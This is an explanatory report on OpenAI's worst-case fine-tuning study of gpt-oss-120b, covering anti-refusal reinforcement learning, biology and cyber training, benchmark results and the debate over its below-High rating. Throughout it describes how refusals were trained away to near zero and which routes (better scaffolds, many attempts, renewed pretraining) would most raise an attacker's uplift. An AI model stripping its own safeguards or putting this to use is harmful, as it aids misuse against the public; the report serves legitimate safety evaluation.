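OpenAI started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, a copy of the weights saved shortly before training ended. Wallace and colleagues describe its capabilities as similar to the released model's, though the scores in their paper are not exactly comparable with those in the model card. They did not apply the procedure to the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

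OpenAI's main method was to train gpt-oss further with RL. It considered RL the most suitable technique for a malicious fine-tuner because RL can add skills and change refusal behaviour while leaving the model's reasoning largely intact. Because gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL on a broad range of tasks, the researchers expected improvements in particular areas but no dramatic change in general ability. They set the model to its highest reasoning effort throughout.

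OpenAI removed the model's refusals through anti-refusal training, in which a grader rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The aim was to make the model comply without changing how well it could answer. A clumsy attempt to remove refusals can damage a model, and its scores would then understate what a careful attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues report that refusals fell to nearly 0% on unsafe prompts, while the model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They tested this anti-refusal version separately in all their experiments, which helps distinguish the effect of compliance from the effect of extra skill.

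OpenAI wanted the biology version to be better at finding information and solving practical laboratory problems. gpt-oss could already use a browser, but the researchers trained it further to search, read the results and continue reasoning, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. They also trained it on the anti-refusal data and on biology questions from public and internal sources. OpenAI had made one of the internal sets with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down.

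The researchers gave special attention to finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In early tests, the model had been furthest behind human experts on this task, and outside reviewers also urged OpenAI to train for it. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to identify them, so experts didn't have to write each training example by hand.

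**Cybersecurity.** OpenAI trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles where the player has to break into a program or system to recover a hidden piece of text, the "flag". They suit RL because a computer can check whether the model has found the flag. The exercises covered cryptography, forensics, attacks on web applications and several other areas. The model worked in a contained environment with a command line and standard security-testing tools. The researchers hoped it would learn to carry out a longer series of steps towards a working attack.

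OpenAI also gave the model a web browser, which it could have used to cheat, since people often publish solutions to old exercises. To prevent this, OpenAI used o3 to find websites that hosted solutions and blocked them, along with any page containing an exercise's flag or, in most cases, its name. OpenAI reports seeing no cheating through the browser. The training exercises were at high-school or college level or had no assigned level. OpenAI kept the professional-level exercises for the final test and used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

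Extra training made less difference in cybersecurity than in biology. Most of the biology version's improvement came from compliance and browsing, but gpt-oss already complied with the cyber exercises, and browsing rarely helped it solve them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses on long tasks, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

The researchers therefore tried other ways to raise gpt-oss's scores. They trained it to imitate successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3, and they had it propose several possible next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Extrapolating from their results, they also estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws on a private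 machine, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would risk attracting attention.

### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

OpenAI did not create a version of gpt-oss for AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model was far from High capability in this area. They also argue that further training would have added little, because the main RL training had already included many software engineering and research tasks and the released model was probably close to its best at them. OpenAI tested the released and anti-refusal versions on its self-improvement benchmarks without additional training.

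The cyber results give this argument some support, since cybersecurity also depends heavily on carrying out long tasks with tools, and specialised training barely helped there. But OpenAI did not run a similar experiment for self-improvement and relied on its expectation instead.

### Why OpenAI kept the altered models private

OpenAI published its method but withheld the weights of the altered models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even the description could help an attacker, but they decided that the benefit of openness outweighed this risk because they gave only high-level details, such as using RL to remove refusals and improve browsing. The weights would have been far more useful to an attacker, who could have benefited from OpenAI's expert data and internal training system without needing either.

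Withholding the fine-tuned versions makes the findings harder to check. Other researchers can fine-tune gpt-oss themselves, but they can't reproduce the same versions without OpenAI's data and training system. Lower scores might only mean that their training was worse, while a higher score would show that OpenAI had not reached the model's limit.

### Where the simulation could fall short

Wallace and colleagues concede that they may not have brought out the full capabilities of gpt-oss. They had little earlier work on open-weight releases to learn from, and they identify weaknesses in their data, software and choice of training method.

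The datasets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. For example, the cyber exercises included plenty of cryptography but no real-world zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). Skilled attackers are dangerous largely because they can find and exploit such flaws, and a model trained only on puzzles with known solutions gets limited practice at this.

The scaffolds were also basic. The model had a browser or a command line and worked mostly alone. Wallace and colleagues cite studies in which systems that track progress and delegate work to several AI agents did better at hacking. They add that specialised security software, or combining gpt-oss with other models, could also help. The basic scaffolding is a significant gap because the Preparedness Framework tells testers to use the best available. An attacker can also add a better scaffold at any time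 without retraining the model.

OpenAI did not try renewed pre-training, in which an attacker would train gpt-oss on large amounts of new text before fine-tuning it. RL mostly teaches a model to make better use of its existing knowledge, and Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge. Besides filtering out hazardous biology, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text it used from several other biology datasets. An attacker could try to train the model on some of this missing material.

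There is some evidence that restoring the biology data would not produce a quick gain. OpenAI's o4-mini performs about as well as gpt-oss on general benchmarks, but OpenAI had not cut its biology data in the same way. The researchers gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and expected it to do better at biology, yet the two models performed similarly. This suggests that halving gpt-oss's biology data made little difference. It is weaker evidence about the documents that the filter removed, and Wallace and colleagues still list restoring them as a possible source of further gains.

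The attacker OpenAI describes could afford to try this. At the rental prices above, a tenth of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $360,000 to $740,000. Finding suitable text would be the hard part, but OpenAI assumes the attacker can collect data in harmful fields. Of the omissions the researchers admit, this one is the hardest to reconcile with their assumptions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method for OpenAI and pointed out a case outside the threat model. Someone with more resources than the simulated attacker might make gpt-oss more dangerous, by accident or on purpose. For example, a biology start-up might do major retraining and then release the new weights for others to use. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider such cases.

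The start-up would not need bad intentions. It might spend tens of millions of dollars making gpt-oss a better laboratory assistant, then publish the result for the same reasons OpenAI published the original. An attacker could download that version and would only have to remove its refusals, which is the easiest part of the procedure OpenAI simulated. The attacker's budget would no longer limit how capable the model could become, because the start-up would have paid for the improvements.

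Companies do retrain and republish other developers' models. Wallace and colleagues cite several "uncensored" models, including R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the search company Perplexity retrained and released in 2025. Retraining a model to be much better at biology would take more work, and METR did not estimate how likely anyone was to do it with gpt-oss.

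## What the fine-tuned models could do in biology and cybersecurity

After fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b answered written questions about biological threats better than human experts did, but it was much worse than experts at diagnosing failed laboratory procedures. Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model did slightly worse on professional hacking exercises than o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models, and it never completed an attack on a simulated network without help.

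All the scores for gpt-oss and o3 are as of August 2025 and come from two OpenAI documents. The documents don't always agree, partly because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint, while OpenAI's model card covers the release version. Both use o3 as a reference point because OpenAI had already judged it below High in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers removed o3's refusals and gave it a browser for the biology tests, but used the ordinary o3 for the cybersecurity tests, where it refused only 0.7% of the time.

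### The biology scores

OpenAI ran five biology tests. Most use harmless questions about laboratory work as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The long-form questions were the only test on which the released model often refused to answer.

Wallace and colleagues published their biology scores as a bar chart. The percentages below for that chart come from a later online summary of the paper, so differences of a point or two mean little. The virology entries come from OpenAI's description of the results, which gives no exact scores.

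| Test | Human baseline | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Refusals removed, plus browsing | Full biology version | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | About 20% (experts) | 0% | 62.5% | 66.9% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% (expert consensus), 63% (80th-percentile expert) | 68.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above 40% | Above 40% | Above 40% | Above 40% | Highest score |
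| ProtocolQA | 54% (strong expert result), 42% (median expert) | 26.5% | 22.5% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | 23.0% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 25.7% | 32.2% |

An 80th-percentile expert is one who scored higher than about four-fifths of the experts who took the test.

### Tests of knowledge

OpenAI wrote the long-form questions with Gryphon Scientific. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, and test whether a model can supply sensitive information accurately. A language model grades each answer against a detailed rubric. OpenAI compared these grades with a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted the rubric and the grader in response.

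The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After OpenAI trained it only to stop refusing, it scored 62.5%, and the full biology version scored 71.5%. Human experts scored about 20%. Part of the gap between the models and the experts probably comes from the format, because the rubric gives credit for covering many points, and a language model can write a long, wide-ranging answer far more easily than a person can. Even so, gpt-oss clearly held a lot of the information, and anti-refusal training alone was enough to make it provide most of it.

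The tacit knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions, also written with Gryphon Scientific. Some depend on facts that a person could normally learn only by knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors. Others cover problems whose answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI never published the questions, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers during training.

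The test's two human baselines are the experts' consensus score of 80% and the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%. OpenAI calculated the consensus score by taking the answer most experts chose for each question. A group usually scores higher this way than its members do individually, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. Every model OpenAI tested, including the released gpt-oss, scored above 63% but below 80%.

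The biology version and o3 were nearly level here, and it isn't clear which did better. Wallace and colleagues write that the biology version was one point ahead, but o3 is about one point ahead in the chart values in the table, and OpenAI also names o3 as the top scorer in the model card. The different checkpoints could explain why the two documents disagree.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied the virology test's 350 questions about troubleshooting experiments. The standard test includes images, which gpt-oss cannot process. After outside reviewers raised the problem, OpenAI also ran text-only versions to make the comparison fairer. All the models scored above the human average of 40%, and o3 scored highest. OpenAI notes that a text-only model is less useful for laboratory work that depends on visual information.

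### Tests of debugging

The results are very different for ProtocolQA, a test from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, and describes what happened when someone followed it. The model must then explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI converted 108 of the original multiple-choice questions to short-answer questions, which are harder because the model has to find the mistake without a list of options.

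Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test as the human baseline. Their median score was 42%. OpenAI also gives a higher baseline of 54%, but describes it inconsistently, as the experts' consensus score in the model card and as the 80th-percentile score in the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

The biology version answered 28.2% of the 108 questions correctly. It would have needed about 15 more correct answers to match the median expert and about 28 more to reach the higher baseline. o3 scored 39.2%, also below the median expert.

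These scores are corrected. METR (2025) reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated models' performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. The correction was important because, of the four biology tests METR considered, ProtocolQA was the only one on which o3 hadn't beaten the expert baseline.

A model with a browser could also cheat on this test by finding the original, correct protocol. OpenAI blocked websites that might contain it, used a classifier to flag suspicious browsing, and had people review every flagged case. But blocking websites doesn't help if the protocol was in the model's training data. The questions use commonly published procedures, so gpt-oss may have been trained on many of them.

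OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this problem. It asked scientists with PhDs to write out protocols they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. If a scientist had adapted a protocol from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. The scientists wrote three questions about each protocol, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. Many of the mistakes involve physical technique, such as how someone breaks up a tissue sample. The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after other experts checked them.

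Twelve experts answered one question for each protocol, and their 80th-percentile score of 36.4% was the baseline. The biology version scored 25.7% and o3 scored 32.2%.

The evidence for a shortfall is weaker here than on ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues tested the models on the same 52 questions as the experts, so each question was worth almost two percentage points, and the biology version was only five or six correct answers below the baseline. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile also depends on the scores of two or three people, so a different group could easily have set it several points higher or lower. But gpt-oss and o3 both fell short on two debugging tests built in different ways, so the weakness is less likely to be an accident of one set of questions.

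### What each step of the biology training added

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply, to browse better and to answer biology questions, and the scores show roughly how much each of these contributed.

Making the model more willing to answer accounted for most of the gain on the long-form questions. It made no real difference to the tacit knowledge score, since the released model was already willing to answer those questions. Browsing raised that score by about eight points, probably because the test covers obscure facts, many of which are online. Adding the biology data then raised it by only 0.3 points.

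Nothing OpenAI tried made the model much better at debugging lab protocols. From the released model to the full biology version, the score rose by 1.7 points on ProtocolQA, or about two questions, and by 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench, or between one and two questions. These gains may be noise, and so may the four-point drop on ProtocolQA after anti-refusal training, which amounts to about four questions.

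The lack of progress on ProtocolQA is notable because OpenAI had trained the model on similar tasks. The training data included the protocols into which o3 had inserted errors; BioLP-bench, a public test of how well models understand laboratory protocols; and a set of DNA cloning questions from LAB-Bench, the collection that ProtocolQA comes from.

There are at least two possible explanations. Debugging may depend on practical experience that is rare in text. Or OpenAI may not have had enough good examples, because it used o3 to write the errors, and these could be easier than the ones people make in the lab, or just different. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would make the weakness hard for an attacker to overcome.

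### Asking the same question many times

OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would do better if it answered each question repeatedly. An attacker could easily try this, because it needs computing power but no training.

A user with no expertise often can't tell which of several biology answers is correct, so generating more of them isn't enough. The user can get around this by choosing the most common answer, a method called consensus sampling. If a model picks the right option 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes over the other options, the right option will almost certainly be the most common after enough attempts. But if the model consistently gets a question wrong, more attempts make it more likely that the most common answer is wrong.

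Wallace and colleagues found that increasing the number of votes did not improve gpt-oss's score on the tacit knowledge test, which suggests that the model repeated most of its remaining mistakes across attempts. The result also makes the comparison with the experts' 80% consensus score more convincing, because that score combined many people's answers and gpt-oss still fell short even with many of its own answers combined.

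The method only works when there are few possible answers and a program can count how often each occurs. The result therefore doesn't show whether repeated attempts would help with open-ended debugging, where someone would first have to decide which answers give the same diagnosis.

### The effect of halving some biology data

Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. The comparison relies on the two models being about equally capable in general. OpenAI reported, for example, that gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9% with tools on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 99.5% for o4-mini.

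This was not a controlled experiment, because the models differ in other ways, and one of those differences could have made up for the missing data. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have had to train two otherwise identical models, one on the full datasets and one on the reduced ones. The small effect of halving a dataset is also unsurprising, because a model can often learn the same fact from another document.

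### SecureBio's external tests

OpenAI worked with SecureBio to run four more tests. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, three of them are not public, and SecureBio designed them to cover abilities relevant to real misuse, not just textbook knowledge.

- **Virology Capabilities Test:** questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, which may have several correct options. This is an updated version of the virology test in the model card, and human experts averaged 22% on the original set, which includes images. gpt-oss took 101 questions that don't need images.
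- **Human Pathogen Capabilities Test:** questions on the knowledge needed to work with particular pathogens that experts selected.
- **Molecular Biology Capabilities Test:** 200 questions on a broad range of basic laboratory methods.
- **World-Class Biology:** 70 open-ended questions on specialised topics that only a small number of experts know well.

Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned gpt-oss models performed about as well as o3 on average across the four tests, and somewhat better than the open model DeepSeek R1. Their paper's online summary lists scores for the biology version of about 54% on human pathogens, 49% on molecular biology and 48% on World-Class Biology. These are also approximate readings of a chart, but they fit the pattern in OpenAI's own tests. Browsing added about five points on human pathogens and eight on World-Class Biology, and the extra biology training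 brought no noticeable further gain.

SecureBio's wider assessment was less favourable to gpt-oss. It included longer biological design problems, tasks in which the model worked as an agent, and manual attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it. OpenAI's summary is that gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". The two results are compatible because a model can match another on questions with short, gradable answers and still be less dependable on a long task, where one bad step can ruin the result.

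### Professional hacking exercises

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used more than 100 capture-the-flag exercises from public competitions. An in-house expert sorted them into high-school, college and professional levels. The professional exercises require at least two linked steps to break into a system, and nobody can solve them by copying a textbook example.

OpenAI had trained the cyber version on the easier exercises, so the professional ones were the fair test. On those, it scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI. On the college exercises, o3 came first and the untuned gpt-oss came second.

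Wallace and colleagues found that the cyber version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss on the professional exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error. The gap with o3 is also imprecise, because several of the cyber scores have error ranges a few points wide. The researchers calculated these ranges by resampling the model's attempts at each exercise, so the ranges account for random variation between attempts but not for the choice of exercises. A different set of professional exercises might have changed the scores by more than that variation.

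There is no measured human baseline for these exercises. The researchers expected that a cybersecurity professional could solve most of them.

### How the number of attempts affects the score

OpenAI let each model try every exercise 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. This is a sensible measure for hacking because it is usually obvious whether an attempt worked, and one success can be enough.

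Pass@12 also produces much higher scores than a single attempt. If a model solved an exercise only once in 16 tries, a random selection of 12 of those tries would include the success 75% of the time, so its estimated pass@12 would be 75%, compared with about 6% for a single attempt.

If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the formula is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. For a single exercise, the chance of at least one success rises quickly as k increases. Across a whole test it can rise much more slowly, because some exercises may be easy for the model and others almost impossible.

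Take an invented test with two tasks. The model solves one of them 50% of the time and the other 0.2% of the time.

| Number of tries | Chance of solving the easier task | Chance of solving the harder task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 2.4% | 51% |
| 367 | Almost 100% | 52% | 76% |

The first few tries nearly guarantee success on the easier task, and after that the average can rise only through the harder one. The true score after 12 tries is 51%. Putting the single-try average of 25% into the formula, as if both tasks were equally hard, would give 97%.

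Wallace and colleagues allowed for this slowdown when they estimated how many tries gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional exercises. They replaced the number of tries, k, with k raised to a power α:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, this is the same as the simpler formula. When α is lower, each additional try adds less. If α were 0.5, for example, 12 tries would count as about 3.5 independent ones, and 367 tries as about 19. The researchers fitted p and α to their results, extended the curve, and found that it reached 75% at 367 tries.

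The figure of 367 is a rough estimate, and the researchers themselves call it naive. OpenAI describes 16 attempts per exercise in the model card. If the curve is based on a similar number, the researchers extended it to more than 20 times as many attempts as they had observed. Their formula also assumes that the score eventually approaches 100%, which would be wrong if gpt-oss could never solve some of the exercises.

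The invented test shows why that assumption matters. If the harder task were impossible, the average after 12 tries would be 50% instead of 51%, a difference too small to notice in a real experiment. After 367 tries, it would still be 50% instead of 76%. We can therefore infer very little from a dozen tries about what hundreds would achieve. gpt-oss could need well over 367 tries to reach 75%, or might never reach it. It could also need fewer if the hard exercises are easier than the fitted curve implies.

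Wallace and colleagues are also inconsistent about the target. Their main estimate is for 75%, but they write in a chart caption that gpt-oss would need hundreds of tries to reach a "professional human level" of 50%, although they had no human baseline.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Capture-the-flag exercises are self-contained puzzles, so OpenAI used five simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, to test whether a model could carry out a whole operation. The hardest requires the model to move between several machines belonging to an online shop and exploit a series of weaknesses. Tasks in the four easier ones include gaining higher access rights on a small network and using a badly written web application to reach a protected machine. OpenAI considers all five simpler than a real company's network and expected that a professional could solve them all.

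No model solved any of the tests unaided. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each test and scored unaided performance by pass@12, so one unlucky attempt can't explain the failures. A score of zero indicates what gpt-oss could do alone in August 2025, but not how close it came to succeeding. OpenAI therefore also tested the models with hints that gave them a rough plan of the attack.

The two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that some succeeded with them. In the model card, OpenAI states that no model could solve any scenario, with or without hints. The different checkpoints of gpt-oss probably explain part of the discrepancy, but they wouldn't explain a change in o3's results. OpenAI does not comment on it.

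The difference matters in practice because a skilled attacker could supply the plan. If gpt-oss could complete some of these attacks when given a rough outline, it might save that attacker work even though it couldn't run the operation itself. If it failed even with hints, it would be much less useful for this purpose. The unaided score is the same in both documents.

### Why the cyber training added so little

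gpt-oss already complied with the cyber exercises, so removing refusals gained nothing, and it rarely used the browser. Even after OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to solve exercises with a browser, it made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases. A classifier that Wallace and colleagues used to review the attempts found that browsing produced information that helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Some of this may be due to OpenAI's precautions, which blocked websites with solutions to the exercises. A real attacker has no such restriction, but a published solution to a competition puzzle wouldn't help much against a real target.

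Most failures came from general weaknesses on long tasks rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. For example, the model misread tool output or gave up and guessed the answer, and on the simulated networks it sometimes used the hints poorly. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks before the experiment, so training on a few hundred puzzles was unlikely to fix these weaknesses.

Training gpt-oss to imitate another model's successful attempts did not help either. Such training can work poorly when the examples are worded unnaturally for the model, so the researchers also had gpt-oss rewrite each step in its own words before training on it. This did not improve the results.

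These explanations suggest that an attacker would gain more by making gpt-oss better at long tasks in general, or by building software to manage its time and keep it on track, than by collecting more hacking exercises.

o3 was a strong model to compare gpt-oss with in August 2025, but AI hacking ability has improved quickly since then, and o3 is now far from the frontier. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and by December the company expected its upcoming models to pose a "high" risk. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows that the best scores on Cybench, the public benchmark OpenAI used to decide when to stop training the cyber version, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. In *Responding to the next frontier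 of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra, then an upcoming model. In September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had designated the model Critical.

### Self-improvement

OpenAI's self-improvement tests covered software engineering and AI research. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%, below o3's 69.1%. In another test, models had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had made, and hidden checks determined whether the new code worked. The gpt-oss models scored only two points below o4-mini on that test.

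The most demanding test was PaperBench, in which a model has to reproduce a published AI research paper from scratch by writing the code and running the experiments. OpenAI used ten papers and didn't let the models browse the web. OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini still performed best across all its self-improvement tests.

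## How OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High capability

No test measures High capability directly, so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had to infer from proxy scores that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was below High. OpenAI never set the inference out as a formal argument, but the model card and the paper by Wallace and colleagues support this reconstruction:

1. OpenAI's o3 model is below High. This rests on a judgement the SAG made in April 2025, and it fails if the group was wrong about o3.
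2. Fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 overall. This rests on test scores, and it fails if gpt-oss is better at something the tests don't measure.
3. Fine-tuned gpt-oss missed the indicative thresholds for debugging laboratory protocols. This rests on two tests, and it matters only if a model that does badly on them couldn't give a novice meaningful help.
4. gpt-oss is therefore below High.

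Steps 1 and 2 are enough to reach the conclusion if both are true. Step 3 adds more direct evidence, but only about biology.

### How close o3 was to High

o3 was the first model OpenAI launched under version 2 of the framework. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company reported that the SAG had found o3 below High in all three Tracked Categories. But it also wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". o3 could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI considered this risk limited because such experts know a great deal already.

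So in biology, OpenAI was comparing gpt-oss with a model that it placed just below the High threshold. If the SAG had rated o3 slightly too low, a model about as capable as o3 could also be High. OpenAI also had far more protection against a mistaken rating with o3 than with gpt-oss. It deployed what it called "significant mitigations" for o3 in the framework's risk areas, although a model below High didn't require them.

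Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), objects that OpenAI didn't explain how it concluded that o3 was below the High capability threshold or what results would have changed its mind. He thinks o3's biology scores suggest dangerous capability, or at least don't rule it out.

Step 2 is better supported. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests and about the same on average on SecureBio's, even though OpenAI had given gpt-oss extra biology training and had only removed refusals from the version of o3 it used. But the two models were almost level on the knowledge tests. The clearest gap was in protocol debugging, where o3 led by 11 percentage points on ProtocolQA. If o3 was just below High, the case that gpt-oss was comfortably below High depends largely on that gap and on SecureBio's view that gpt-oss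 was less reliable and thorough.

The inference is stronger in cybersecurity because o3 was further from the threshold. In April, o3 solved 59% of the professional hacking exercises with 12 attempts at each, but it couldn't complete an attack on a simulated network unless OpenAI gave it code that solved part of the problem. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, found that o3 solved none of the firm's four hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Wallace and colleagues argue that doing badly on such tests is a strong sign that a model lacks skills needed to carry out attacks by itself, though doing well would not prove that it had High capability.

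Even here, OpenAI didn't define success. It wrote that o3 had not "sufficiently" succeeded at the professional exercises, but Stein-Perlman points out that Deep Research had solved 70% of them without using the internet, and that OpenAI never said what score would concern it. The results on simulated networks are easier to interpret because no model completed any of the networks unaided.

### How much depended on ProtocolQA

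METR concluded that ProtocolQA seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would class a model as High, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. METR made several recommendations about ProtocolQA.

The count of three out of four depends on which baseline one uses, because OpenAI gives two for some tests.

| Biology test | Human baseline | o3 |
|---|---|---|
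| Long-form biorisk questions | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% (expert consensus) | Below |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median expert) | Above in April 2025, below after a correction |
| ProtocolQA | 54% (expert consensus) | Below |

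o3 beat the highest baseline on only two of the four tests. In April it beat the lowest baseline on all four, with its best version scoring 43% on ProtocolQA. That was one point above the median expert, a difference of about one question out of 108. In July, after doing more to stop o3 from finding the answers online, OpenAI reported a lower score that was below the median.

In April, before the correction, the SAG judged o3 to be below High even though the model had beaten at least one human baseline on every biology test in the system card. The group must have either expected more than a median score on ProtocolQA or given weight to other evidence, but OpenAI hasn't explained which.

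Scoring above the human average on OpenAI's virology test can hardly be a sign of High capability, because even GPT-4o, a much older model, did so. But *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that o3 also did well against a tougher standard, outperforming 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

An outside reviewer recommended removing ProtocolQA from OpenAI's thresholds because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test as a "required component" of the assessment, saying it provided "a unique safety signal" and that removing it would leave a major gap.

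This could mean that OpenAI must run the test, or that a model must pass it to count as High. If a model must pass it, keeping ProtocolQA was the less cautious choice, because every model OpenAI had tested failed it, which made a High classification less likely. Keeping the test would still be reasonable if debugging is essential to helping a novice.

There is a good argument that troubleshooting ability is relevant to whether a model has High capability. Experiments often fail, and a novice with no experienced colleague to ask would need the model to work out why. In its later Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI distinguishes a model that can troubleshoot common problems from one whose expert-like information "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". It places the second ability in a tier that it defines in the same way as High.

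It is less clear that a model must debug protocols as well as a PhD scientist to give a novice useful help. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong post about an earlier OpenAI system card (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), asks whether ProtocolQA is clearly easier than helping a novice. This is the right question for any test meant to rule out a danger, because failing an easier task is good evidence that a model can't do a harder one. But if matching experts on ProtocolQA is harder than giving a novice useful help, a model could fail the test and still be dangerous.

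OpenAI's definition of High compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, but the baselines compare the model with experts. If a novice could solve 5% of the ProtocolQA problems alone, a model that solves 28% might help that person a great deal, even though it scores far below the median expert. OpenAI gives no novice score for ProtocolQA, so readers can't tell how large the difference between a novice and the model would be.

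Later research suggests that the difference can be large, at least on tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave some novices access to language models and others only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, the novices with language models were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so a model's own score can overstate what a novice will get from it.

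These were computer-based tasks, and laboratory work is harder to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that biology benchmarks don't capture the hands-on skills needed to carry out a protocol, and that studies in real laboratories have been rare and small. A model could therefore pass every written test and still fail to help a novice complete the laboratory work. The proxy tests can overstate or understate a model's capability, and ProtocolQA alone can't establish whether gpt-oss reached the High threshold.

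OpenAI depended less on ProtocolQA because gpt-oss missed the baseline on TroubleshootingBench too. But o3 also missed both baselines in the August results. This makes steps 1 and 3 less independent than they look, because any doubt about using poor debugging as evidence that gpt-oss was below High also applies to o3.

### The thresholds OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI calls its final decision on a model's capability level a "holistic judgment". If the scores don't cross the indicative thresholds, the SAG "may" conclude that the model isn't High. The framework has no rule for models that cross some thresholds and miss others.

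Readers can't work out from the results what rule OpenAI used to decide whether a model was below High capability. The released gpt-oss, with no malicious fine-tuning, beat the 80th-percentile expert on the tacit knowledge test and the average human on the virology test, but OpenAI reported that it was below the indicative thresholds for High. Either the thresholds for those tests are higher than these human baselines, or a model has to cross several thresholds together.

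In one of its six most urgent recommendations, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, and for the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. It also explained that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure.

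METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published the fine-tuning paper. This time OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means writing down how one will interpret a result before seeing it, which stops people from changing the threshold afterwards. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure it had used to register them. In the model card, OpenAI listed clarifying the criteria among the recommendations it had implemented, but METR counted that one as only partially addressed.

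METR had also described how the published paper differed from an earlier draft on this subject. It removed the passage at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential, and said that this did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI published one threshold, the 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench. It added that test after the reviewers had commented on the assessment's method, so it had little time to set the threshold in advance. OpenAI doesn't state whether it chose the threshold before or after seeing the models' scores.

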